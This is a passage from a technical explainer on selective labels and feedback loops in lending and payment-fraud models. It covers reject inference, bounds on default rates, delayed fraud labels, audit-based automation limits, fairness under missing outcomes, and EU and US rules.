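Without the extra assumption, the officers' records still narrow the range of possible default rates. The strict officer's records allow an overall rate from 4.9%, if none of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 34.9%, if all of them would have. The lenient officer's records allow 9% to 19%. Both officers drew from the same population, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, here between 9% and 19%. Chen and colleagues prove that limits found this way are as narrow as the data permit.

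Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. A model trained for the worst case within the limits was more accurate than one trained with the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the formula's assumption. They suggest that the ratio is hard to estimate, and it would be especially unstable when the officers' approval rates are close together. Weighting the approved loans by their recorded features hardly helped. All the loans had passed a real lender's screening, so the test leaves out the applicants who are hardest to judge.

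Some statisticians look for the opposite of an instrument, a *shadow variable*, which predicts default but has no effect on approval once default and the other features are taken into account. Bücker explains that lenders rarely have one because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use any recorded characteristic that predicts them, which makes that characteristic affect approval. He found no usable shadow variable in either the German bank's records or a second, much larger set. A usable one would probably have to be something the lender did not know when it decided but could still find out about the people it refused.

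### When one model replaces the officers

A single model with one cut-off gives the same answer to every applicant with the same file, so there is no lenient reviewer to learn from. Contraction can then test only rules stricter than the current one, and no instrument remains because only the file affects approval. Automation therefore removes the variation both methods need, even if it makes each decision more consistent and better documented.

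Decisions from before the automation remain useful for a while, but they involve earlier applicants and economic conditions. The lender can also learn from changing its cut-off. If it lowers the minimum score from 60 to 55, it starts to see outcomes for people who score between 55 and 59. It still learns nothing about those below 55, and it can't easily separate the effect of the change from anything else that happened that month.

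Other lenders can also act as lenient reviewers. A credit bureau's records may show that someone the lender refused got a loan elsewhere and repaid it. This is informative, though the other lender may have offered different terms or known more about the applicant. If most lenders buy the same credit score, they will tend to refuse the same people, and no such record will exist for them.

An operator that uses language models could recreate the missing variation by sending cases to different models at random. Payments that one model would block and another would allow would then sometimes go through, and chargebacks would show which model was right. This is a form of random pass-through limited to cases where the models disagree. It can't detect legitimate payments that all the models would block.

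### Best and worst cases

An operator with no second reviewer can still calculate the range in which the true rate must lie. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and refuses 30% of them. Of the 700 borrowers it accepts, 35 default. If all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants is 35/1,000, or 3.5%. If all 300 would have defaulted, it is 335/1,000, or 33.5%. The width of this range equals the share of applications refused, however many applications there are.

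The range can be much wider in real portfolios. Mansouri assembled Lending Club's records for 2012, in which 390,644 applications led to 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of those ended in default. Because the outcomes of the other applications are unknown, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2.2% to 88.6%. Without an assumption, the share of a payment company's blocks that are mistaken could likewise be anywhere from none to all.

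An assumption about unrecorded factors narrows the range. Let *p* be the default rate of accepted applicants, and suppose that the odds of default for refused applicants with the same features are at most Γ times as high. Their default rate is then at most:

Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

Suppose that the 1,000 applicants look alike on paper and that refused applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones. Five percent of the accepted applicants default.

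| Largest effect of unrecorded factors | Default rate of refused applicants | Default rate of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None (Γ = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Odds up to 3 times as high | 5% to 13.6% | 5% to 7.6% |
| Odds up to 10 times as high | 5% to 34.5% | 5% to 13.8% |
| No limit | 5% to 100% | 5% to 33.5% |

Setting Γ to 1 means assuming that outcomes are missing at random. The lender can't estimate the right value from its own records, but it can calculate how large Γ would have to be to change its decision. If a loan is profitable when the risk of default is below 20%, the refused applicants would be worth lending to unless their odds were more than 4.75 times as high. The lender can compare this figure with the effects of facts it does record. If even a past bankruptcy only triples the odds in its data, something an officer noticed in an interview probably doesn't raise them nearly fivefold.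 This comparison is a judgement, but it gives people who disagree about the refused applicants a specific figure to debate.

For the Lending Club applicants, the same calculation with Γ = 3 gives an overall default rate of 16% to 34%. This doesn't adjust for differences in features between accepted and refused applicants, which would be difficult to do. Mansouri points out that the company recorded the amount requested for refused applications, but for loans it recorded the amount after any reduction by its credit department. It also recorded credit scores differently for the two groups, so an accepted and a refused applicant with the same recorded values may have differed in fact.

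Bounds don't label anyone, so they make a poor training set, although a lender can train against the worst case they allow, as Valdrighi and colleagues do. They are mainly useful for exposing conclusions that depend on a hidden assumption. For example, SR-Fraud's estimate of false blocks assumes that payments one risk level lower are a good stand-in, which is a much stronger assumption than a limit on Γ.

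### Trusting experts who agree

Some cases have no overlap because every expert makes the same decision. If all loan officers refuse applicants with forged documents, the lender has no outcomes for those applicants, but it doesn't need them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selective labels often fail, even when the file contains everything the experts knew, because consistent refusals leave some kinds of applicants with no outcomes. The paper proposes treating the experts' agreement as a label.

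De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues developed the idea for US child abuse hotlines in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call worker decides whether a report deserves a home visit. Existing models predict whether a child will end up in foster care. That outcome depends on an investigation and misses children whom other kinds of help would protect.

Only one worker handles each call, so nobody can check directly whether workers agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then use *influence functions* to estimate how much a prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly less. If the model is confident and its prediction depends on many workers instead of one or two, they infer that the workers would agree. A second model learns from the workers' decision in those cases and from the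 recorded outcome in all others. It was significantly more precise on cases that workers considered high-risk but that the foster-care label missed.

The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. Suppose a lender's officers all distrust self-employed applicants and refuse 980 out of 1,000, although only 100 would default. The method would record all 980 refusals as defaults, and the next model would predict that nearly all self-employed applicants will default. Even if the 20 who got loans all repaid, they would be too few to correct the model. A shared bias is therefore more damaging than one officer's prejudice, which would show up as disagreement.

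De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded data can't show whether the experts are right. They suggest checking whether the inferred agreement falls more heavily on some demographic groups. A large difference could indicate bias, but it could also reflect a real difference in risk. Finding no difference doesn't show that the experts are unbiased either, especially if the bias concerns a trait the check leaves out, such as self-employment.

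Agreement between decisions is even weaker evidence that they are correct when one model makes them all. A model that refuses the same kind of applicant a million times is repeating one judgement, and ten copies of a language model with different instructions are not independent experts. An operator that treats such consistency as evidence would be labelling cases with the model's own past decisions.

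### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends mainly on who made the past decisions. If many officers made them, their records can be used for contraction or for bounds based on differences between the officers. A fully automated lender must either extrapolate from accepted applicants or report a wide range.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption in place of an experiment | Typical failure |
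|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | Features of refused applicants | The old model is right about them | Turns its guesses into certainties |
| Parcelling | The same, sorted by score | The lender knows how much riskier refused applicants are | The adjustment is a guess |
| Heckman model | Features, plus ideally something that affects only approval | Unrecorded factors follow bell curves | Poor predictions when the old scorecard decided nearly everything |
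| Bias-aware self-learning | Many refused applicants, some similar to accepted ones | Confident predictions about moderately similar people are mostly right | Learns nothing about very different people |
| Bayesian evaluation | Old scores, with refusals in the right proportion | The old scores are roughly right | Penalises a model that corrects the old one |
| Contraction | Many cases from a lenient reviewer | Random assignment, and agreement on the riskiest cases | Can't test a more lenient rule |
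| Exact formula from differing officers | Several officers with different approval rates | Disputed applicants are typical of all applicants | Impossible or unstable estimates |
| Bounds from differing officers | The same | Random assignment, and no effect of the officer on repayment | A wide range if every officer is strict |
| Bounds with a limit on unrecorded factors | Counts of accepted and refused applicants with similar features | The chosen limit is high enough | False confidence if the limit is too low |
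| Expert consistency | Decisions by many identified experts | Experts who agree are right | Turns a shared bias into labels |

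## How can an operator tell that the loop has gone wrong while outcomes are still pending?

Even approved cases have no outcome at first. An operator may retrain its model several times before learning how the first version's approvals turned out, so it needs warning signs that don't depend on complete records.

### How long outcomes take

The bank that issued a card can file a chargeback and can also report the payment to the card network as fraud. Kern, in *The importance of reporting your cardholders’ debit card fraud*, gives Visa's deadline for these reports as 60 calendar days after the payment, or 30 days after the cardholder notifies the bank. The reports include some fraud that never leads to a chargeback. *Reported Fraudulent Transactions Report* (2025), from the payment company Checkout.com, lists small payments and payments that passed a 3DS check as examples. Its hourly version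 covers payments up to 183 days old.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the label delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender may have to wait for the loan to mature. These are general ranges, not measurements from a particular bank.

Recent months look better than they are because some fraud reports haven't arrived yet. Suppose half of all reports arrive within 30 days of the payment and the rest within 120. An operator that has 500 reports for a group of payments after 30 days should expect about 1,000 eventually. If it compares the 500 with a complete count of 900 from the winter, it will think fraud has almost halved when it has risen. Comparing both groups the same number of days after payment avoids this mistake, as long as banks keep reporting at the same speed. If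 banks speed up and send 60% of reports within 30 days, the operator will have 600 reports by then and will expect 1,200 frauds instead of 1,000.

Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, notes that the delay in reporting fraud varies by bank, country and type of payment. The first labels to arrive therefore overrepresent fraud on cards from prompt banks, and thieves can exploit this by targeting cards from slow banks. Dhama proposes weighting each label by one divided by the probability that the operator approved the payment, the bank reported the fraud and the report arrived in time. In an invented example with 10,000 frauds, the operator approves 6,000, banks report 4,000 of those, and 2,500 reports arrive before the next training run. Each label then stands for four frauds on average. Like other weighting methods, this one fails without overlap, which means that every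 kind of fraud must have some chance of producing a label in time.

### Quick labels from investigated alerts

Some labels arrive much sooner because investigators go looking for them. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system in which a model ranks each day's authorised payments and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards. Those calls produce labels almost immediately, while labels for all other payments arrive with the usual delay.

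The quick labels are current, but they cover only payments the model already found suspicious, so they rarely reveal a new kind of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared ways of training on quick and slow labels, using more than 75 million European online card payments and assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day. A model trained only on quick labels was better at picking out the day's riskiest cards than one trained on all the labels together, but it was by far the worst at ranking payments in general. Training separate models on the quick and slow labels and averaging their estimates produced the most precise alerts.

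The researchers also tried to correct the quick labels by giving less weight to payments that were more likely to trigger an alert. This made the alerts less precise, because those payments were also the most likely to be fraudulent. The same correction worked when they chose the training payments at random from those above €500.

The precision of an operator's alerts is an ambiguous early warning because it depends partly on how much fraud there is to find. In one of the paper's examples, investigators check 100 cards and find that 40 are compromised. The model has found 80% of the compromised cards if there were 50 that day, but only 10% if there were 400, and the operator can't tell which until the slow labels arrive. In the real data, precision peaked in February 2015, when the number of compromised cards was highest, and was low in October 2014, when that number was lowest.

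### Why measures of input drift miss changes in fraud

Features and scores are available at once, so many operators monitor those instead. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which divides cases into groups and compares each group's share now, *p*, with its share in a reference period, *q*:

PSI = sum over groups of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

According to Solozobov, the usual rule of thumb is that a population stability index above 0.2 indicates a significant shift. If large purchases grow from 20% of payments to 40%, the index is 0.196, just below that threshold.

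Because fraud is rare, it can change substantially while the population stability index (PSI) barely moves. Suppose an operator receives 9,000 domestic payments, 90 of them fraudulent, and 1,000 overseas payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Its model flags every overseas payment, catching 100 of the 190 frauds. Thieves then move 90 of their overseas attempts to domestic cards. The model now catches only 10 of the 190, but the domestic share of payments has risen only from 90% to 90.9%, giving a PSI of 0.001.

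If honest customers happened to offset the move, the index would be zero. More generally, a measure calculated only from features and scores can't change unless the features or the model change, even if the link between features and fraud does. Thieves who copy honest customers' spending patterns are trying to produce this situation.

The index can also trigger an alarm over a harmless change, such as holiday shopping. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. An operator that blocks payments should also calculate the index from all attempted payments, since a new blocking rule by itself changes the mix of approved payments.

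### Two tests of proxy monitoring

*Proxy monitoring* tracks substitutes for the missing outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds, including shifts in scores and features, the model's own confidence, disagreement between models, and operational signs such as complaints. The paper tested the first three on 590,540 online payments covering 182 days. It trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then used the monitors to compare each of the next five 30-day periods with the first.

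The monitors detected a change in all five periods when Solozobov added noise to three features, but in none when only the fraud labels changed. They could not have detected the label change, because they never used the labels. Their success with the noise is not very informative either. The noise pushed the PSI of the features to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the alarm threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the monitors would detect a subtle shift.

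The paper relabels frauds as legitimate until the fraud rate falls from 3.6% to 0.2%, and presents this change as thieves evading detection. It looks more like victims no longer reporting fraud.

Solozobov's other test used 1.37 million loans that Lending Club approved between 2008 and 2018, with a model trained on the 2008 loans. Flipping the default labels of up to a quarter of the loans again left every measure unchanged. Even on the unaltered data, all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012 onwards, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much. The combined alarm was already at its maximum, so it couldn't register any further damage. A lender that updated its model and reference period would get fewer alarms, but each update would also make the latest population the baseline for later comparisons.

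Neither paper tests customer complaints or disagreement between models, though both might reveal more about a feedback loop. A rise in complaints could be an early sign of false blocks. Disagreement is useful only if the models have learned from different data. Two models trained on the same approved payments can agree because the same kinds of fraud are missing from their training data.

Some tools estimate performance from the model's own confidence. If a model flags 100 payments and gives each an 80% chance of fraud, the tool estimates that 80 are fraudulent. The estimate stays at 80 even if thieves have stopped making payments like these and all 100 are legitimate.

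### Random audits and the age of evidence

Deng proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* that no monitoring rule can guarantee a limit below 100% on the fraud rate among payments with pending outcomes, unless it relies on an assumption that connects those outcomes to the ones already known. Suppose a system automatically approves 1,000 payments today. The operator has their features and scores, along with the outcomes of older payments. These records would be the same whether all 1,000 payments were legitimate or all were fraudulent, so any monitoring rule would give the same result in both cases. If that result certified that at most 2% of the payments were fraudulent, it would be badly wrong in the case where they all were.

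Deng's answer is to make that assumption explicit and limit automation to what the evidence then supports. The operator audits a random share of all cases, including those it would otherwise decide automatically. It may automatically approve payments below a given score only if:

*U* + *L* × *age* ≤ α

Here *U* is a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate among audited payments in that score range, and *age* is the average age of those audits. The allowance *L* is the most the fraud rate could have risen per day, and α is the highest rate the operator will accept. Automatic blocking has to pass a similar test, with a limit on the share of blocked payments that are legitimate. Payments that pass neither test go to an analyst.

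To show in a single test, with 95% confidence, that the fraud rate is at most 2%, an operator needs 149 audits that find no fraud, assuming nothing has changed since the audits. If the rate could have risen by one percentage point since then, the operator needs 299. If it could have risen by two points, no number of audits is enough. Deng's method requires more audits than this because it repeatedly tests up to 40 cut-offs for each action.

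In one of the paper's examples, 85 of 6,643 audited low-scoring payments were fraudulent, or 1.28%. The cautious estimate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and sent 490 to analysts. The true fraud rate among the approved payments turned out to be 1.48%. But the audits were 15 days old on average, and the calculation assumed the fraud rate hadn't changed since then. By the formula, this cut-off would have failed if the rate could have risen by more than 0.006 percentage points a day.

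Deng tested the method on three public data sets:

| | Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud limit for automatic approval | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share of cases audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Decided automatically, assuming no change** | **84.4%** | **67.4%** | **81.3%** |
| **Review workload, assuming no change** | **24.1%** | **46.0%** | **43.1%** |
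| Decided automatically, if risk can rise by 1% of the limit per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| The same, at 2.5% of the limit | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| The same, at 10% of the limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Automation and workload add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated cases. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and one of the data set's time steps for bitcoin.

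The high automation rates depend on assuming that fraud has not changed since the audits, which is hard to defend when thieves adapt. Deng tried to estimate a realistic allowance for change from past audits, but the results were about 8 to 16 times the entire risk limit, too large to be useful. The operator therefore has to choose the allowance by judgement, and setting it too low is dangerous. In a stress test with the true risk slightly above the limit, the method wrongly permitted automation at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, but up to 61% of the time with half that allowance. A thief who discovers which payments are approved automatically could also raise the fraud rate among them much faster than any allowance based on gradual change would cover.

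The audits were simulated. Deng hid the data sets' labels and revealed a random share of them after a delay, so every audit gave the recorded answer. A real analyst can be wrong, and a real audit of a blocked payment requires releasing it or contacting the cardholder. The method permitted automatic blocking only for bitcoin. In both payment data sets, a person would have had to review every payment the system didn't approve, so these results offer little support for an agent that blocks payments by itself.

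More auditing can reduce the total work, but only up to a point. In a separate comparison for the online payments, analysts reviewed 27.0% of cases at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. The system needs enough audits to justify automation, but too many use up the time that automation saves.

The guarantee also assumes a fixed scoring model. If an agent rewrites its rules every week, the operator can re-sort the old audited cases under the new rules and recalculate. But if the agent used the outcomes of those cases to write the new rules, the operator needs new audits to test them.

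### Shadow running, live trials and replay

Before replacing a model, an operator can test the new one in several ways, which differ in how much of the feedback loop they reproduce. In *shadow running*, the new model scores live payments while the old one keeps making the decisions. The operator sees immediately where the models disagree, but learns the outcomes only of payments that the old model approves. The test also can't show how the new model's blocks would affect its training data, because the new model doesn't block anything.

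*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes a more informative version at the payment company Ant International. For eight weeks, three models scored payments in one of the company's businesses without intervening, so the payments each model rated riskiest could go ahead and produce outcomes. The 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest included 29.8% of those that turned out badly, compared with 7.4% for the company's regularly refitted model. The drawback is that this kind of test lets through fraud that the models could have stopped.

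In a *champion–challenger* test, the operator randomly assigns payments to the old and new models and lets each model decide on the payments it receives. Ant International did this for the next ten weeks, allowing each model to intervene in 0.5% of payments. The new model's chargeback rate, measured by value, was 28% lower than the refitted model's, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 42%. The company counted outcomes up to 25 October 2026, when the payments were 11 to 83 days old and cardholders could still dispute any of them under a 120-day limit. The comparison can still be fair because the delay affects both models, but not if the frauds that one model misses take longer to surface.

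Even a live trial can conceal a feedback loop if both models retrain on the combined records. Each model then learns from payments that the other let through, which partly fills the gaps left by its own blocks. Once the challenger takes over completely, it no longer gets those extra records. To test the loop, the operator would have to retrain each model only on outcomes from its own share of payments for several rounds.

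*Historical replay* runs a new model on old payments whose outcomes are already known. It needs few resources and no waiting, but the model's decisions don't affect the payments that follow, as in the replay of SR-Fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how this can distort results. In live use, investigators block a card once they confirm a fraud, so the thief can't use it again. A replay still includes the thief's later payments, so a model that has learned the card number gets credit for catching the same thief repeatedly. The researchers therefore removed card numbers from the features.

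### Separating three causes of a decline

Suppose a fraud model caught 80% of fraud in January but only 60% in July, after monthly retraining. Customers may have changed, fraudsters may have adapted, or the system's own blocks may have spoiled its training data. The operator can investigate if it has kept a frozen copy of the January model that scores every attempted payment but makes no decisions. For a language-model agent, the copy has to include the rules, the memory and the exact version of the underlying model.

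The operator also needs a random pass-through sample, weighted as described earlier, to represent the payments it blocks. It sets both models to flag the same share of payments, and it waits until the July labels are as old as the January labels were when it measured the 80%.

In January, 80% of payments went to electronics shops and 20% to travel sites, with the same fraud rate at both. The model caught 90% of fraud at the shops and 40% at the travel sites, which gives 80% overall. Any of these changes could have reduced the figure to 60%:

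- **Changed population.** The operator signed up more travel sites, which now receive 60% of payments.
- **Adapting fraudsters.** Thieves at electronics shops learned to split large purchases into small ones, and both models now catch only 65% of fraud there.
- **Censored training data.** Thieves behave as before, but earlier versions blocked so much of the fraud at electronics shops that the retrained model has seen few examples and catches only 65% of it.

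| Share of fraud caught in July | Changed population | Adapting fraudsters | Censored training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Frozen model | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Frozen model, electronics shops | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Frozen model, travel sites | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Frozen model, adjusted to January's mix of payments | 80% | 60% | 80% |

If the frozen model still catches 80%, the problem probably lies in the retraining. If it has also dropped to 60%, the operator recalculates its catch rate using January's mix of payments. A return to 80% suggests that the mix of payments changed, while a rate that stays at 60% suggests that the thieves changed their methods.

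The sample has to be large enough to show these differences. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds in July and the current model would block 600 of them. With a 5% release rate, about 30 of those 600 go through, and the estimate of the model's overall catch rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. At travel sites in the censoring case, only about four such frauds go through, and the standard error is about 12 points.

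The operator knows the mix of payments at once, so it can start checking before the slow labels arrive. It can also phone the cardholders for a random sample of the payments that the current model approved but the frozen model would have blocked. In the censoring case, the full group of such payments would include at least 200 of July's 1,000 frauds. The calls alone can't establish the cause, but within days they can show that the current model is missing fraud the frozen model would have caught.

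Some patterns remain ambiguous even with complete labels. A change in the population looks like adaptation if it involves something the operator doesn't record. For instance, the electronics shops' new customers might come from a region where a gang is already using small purchases. The adjustment for January's mix can't correct for this, because the file has no column for region.

If a frozen model outperforms the current, retrained one, the cause may be censoring, but it could also be false disputes or a software fault. To check, the operator can train another model on the same recent records plus the weighted pass-through payments. If that model does much better than the current one on pass-through payments kept out of its training, censoring was probably at least part of the problem.

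Adaptation can produce the same pattern, because thieves respond to the model that blocks them. They may have found methods that get past the current model but that the frozen January model would still catch. The January model then looks better only because nobody is trying to evade it. To test this, the operator could use the January model again for a random group of merchants. If its advantage fades over the following weeks, adaptation is the more likely explanation, although thieves who move between merchants would make the result less clear.

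Several causes can also occur together. If thieves have adapted and censoring has prevented the new model from learning their methods, both models may catch 60%, and the table would suggest adaptation alone. A model trained with the pass-through payments might catch 75%, which would show that censoring also mattered.

A lender can make the same comparisons with randomly approved loans, but it may wait one to three years for the final outcomes. Missed instalments in the first few months are an earlier sign. They mostly identify borrowers who get into trouble quickly, so a model that has become worse at predicting later defaults could still look sound.

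## Who bears the errors, and what does the law require?

The merchant or bank usually bears most of the loss when a monitoring agent lets a fraud through, but honest customers bear part of the harm when it blocks them by mistake. Because the outcomes of blocked transactions are missing, it can be hard to see which groups suffer most from false blocks.

### Fair on approved applicants, unfair on all of them

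Suppose a lender wants to check whether a new model refuses creditworthy people equally often in two regions. Each region has 800 applicants who would repay.

| Applicants who would repay | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the old model | 700 | 400 |
| Of these, refused by the new model | 35 | 20 |
| **Rate of false refusals in the test** | **5%** | **5%** |
| Refused by the old model | 100 | 400 |
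| Of these, refused by the new model | 60 | 240 |
| **True rate of false refusals** | **12%** | **33%** |

The regions look equal in the test, which covers only people the old model approved. But the new model refuses 60% of the creditworthy people the old model turned away, and region B has four times as many such people.

In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) studied this problem using 7,414 personal loan applications that new customers made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans, only about 67, defaulted within five months. Applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of Australian regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans. By these figures, the bank funded about 41% of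 their applications, compared with 46% of everyone else's.

Models with similar overall accuracy can treat groups very differently. Coston and colleagues' method looks for the model with the smallest gap in average predicted risk between the two groups, subject to a limit on its average loss:

loss(new model) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(current model)

If δ is 1%, the lender considers only models whose loss is at most 1% higher than the current one's. For applicants without a loan, the method uses outcomes predicted by a model trained on funded loans. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that funded and unfunded applicants overlap in their observed characteristics.

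The method reduced the gap when tested on all applicants, and it ranked them about as well as the benchmark models did. When the test included only funded applicants, every model's gap appeared smaller than it was, and the models trained only on funded loans also seemed better at ranking applicants than they were.

A lender can easily avoid part of this mistake. It has every applicant's features, so it can compare average predictions across the whole pool without knowing who would have repaid. It needs the censored outcomes only for measures that compare equally creditworthy people, such as the false refusals in the table.

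Coston and colleagues simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults, using probabilities estimated from a fifth of the applications, so the study doesn't show how unfair the bank's lending was. Their simulation also ensured that outcomes were missing at random. If the bank's staff had used unrecorded information, the filled-in outcomes could have been wrong for one group in particular.

### Correcting for missing outcomes in bail decisions

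A model can also be unfair because its inputs reflect past bias. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) examined this in New York City's bail courts, using arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released later missed court or were rearrested. They measured discrimination as the gap in predicted risk between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released.

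Measuring that gap requires outcomes for detained defendants too. The courts assign judges more or less at random, so each judge sees similar defendants, and some release 85% or more. Suppose 28% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70%, and 31% do when judges release 85%. Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 34% for all defendants. Without the line, the rate could be anywhere from 26% to 41%, based on the more lenient judges' records. The method therefore relies on the trend continuing among defendants whom even lenient judges detain.

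Arnold and colleagues then adjust the inputs. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants with the same chance of misconduct. If the model adds 20 points of risk for a conviction, this input alone raises Black defendants' predicted risk by an average of 2 points. They subtract 0.10 from the conviction variable for every Black defendant, which removes the gap. They remove the gap in every other input the same way, then refit the model.

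Arnold and colleagues found that a conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants a predicted risk 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Their adjusted model removed this gap and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error, a combination they call a rare "free lunch". The two gains came from different steps. Correcting for missing outcomes alone reduced the error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs removed the gap and slightly increased the error.

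An adjusted model built only from released defendants also showed little discrimination. So in these data, the unfairness came from the inputs, and the missing outcomes mainly made the model less accurate. A lender can't assume that filling in its missing outcomes will also make its model fair. The result also depends on what counts as misconduct. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the outcome is biased and the adjustment doesn't correct that bias.

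A lender could use the same method if it assigned applicants to officers at random or approved some applicants at random. Random approval would reveal outcomes directly, but it needs a large sample. If about 20% of borrowers default, comparing two groups' default rates with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 500 random approvals in each group. If one group makes up 5% of refused applicants, the lender would need about 10,000 random approvals to include 500 of its members, unless it gave that group a higher chance of approval.

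### What a false block costs the customer

The payment companies' published results count false blocks but don't show what happened to the customers afterwards. Stripe, for example, reports blocking fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, but that figure doesn't show whether the customers paid another way or went without.

An average rate also doesn't show how the blocks are distributed. Suppose 1,000 customers each make 100 legitimate payments a year, and the system blocks 50 of those payments, or 0.05%. If the blocks are random, about 49 people have a payment blocked, nearly all only once. If they come from a locked-in error about one kind of customer, five people might have ten payments blocked each. Pombal and colleagues' simulation of repeated retraining shows how such a burden can grow for one group, in their case older applicants.

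Random pass-through could measure part of the harm from false blocks. Suppose customers whose payments the operator released at random spend $12 more on average over the next year than customers whose payments it blocked. If 20% of the payments were legitimate, and releasing a fraudulent payment doesn't affect later spending, each false block cost the merchant $60 in later sales. To learn what the customers themselves lost, the operator would have to ask them. Someone who bought the same goods elsewhere may have lost only a few minutes, while someone who couldn't buy medicine or a train ticket may have lost much more.

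Ignoring customers' losses leads an operator to block too much. If *L* is the loss from a missed fraud and *C* is the cost of a false block, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud exceeds:

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a missed fraud costs the operator $50 and a false block costs it $5 in profit. To maximize profit, the operator should block any payment with more than a 9% chance of fraud. If a false block also costs the customer $20 in time and trouble, counting that loss raises the threshold to 33%. Blocking payments between the two thresholds benefits the operator on average, but its customers lose more than it gains.

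### The EU rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act regulates feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, a legal category that carries extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 applies to those that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

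The rule doesn't require any specific method, such as random approvals, a frozen comparison model or a particular fairness test. It also leaves open what it means to continue learning. A system that updates itself after every case clearly does, but a lender that replaces its scorecard once a year could argue that each version is a finished product. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a commentary on the Act, takes the broader view that retraining a hiring system on its own outputs can create a feedback loop. An agent with fixed weights that rewrites its own rules or memory also seems to continue learning in the ordinary sense of the words.

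The rule covers credit scoring but generally not fraud detection. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the law firm William Fry, summarizes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026. Under the draft, a system that scores credit is not high-risk if its main purpose is fraud detection. Systems that detect money laundering are also normally not high-risk unless they help assess creditworthiness. A lender's scorecard would therefore have to meet the feedback rule, but an agent that blocks card payments would not, even though it may update more often and prevent more outcomes from being observed.

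The rule doesn't apply yet. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If retraining doesn't count, a lender could put a scorecard into service in November 2027 and keep retraining it without having to comply.

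The same amendment makes fairness checks easier by letting developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Operators may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Operators of fraud systems may therefore run such checks, but this provision doesn't require them to.

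### US guidance on models

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, summarises the new guidance, which covers testing, validation and monitoring. It contains no specific rule on feedback loops and sets no enforceable standards. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

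The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It therefore still covers a conventional fraud classifier but not a language model that rates payments. It is less clear whether it covers rules that a language model proposes and a program tests statistically, as in SR-Fraud, because the statistical test may bring them back within the definition of a model.

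The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to agents, even though the guidance excludes them. KPMG (2026) says supervisors can still criticise poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators also plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, a bank that wants to keep a frozen model or release some blocked payments at random has to decide for itself how.

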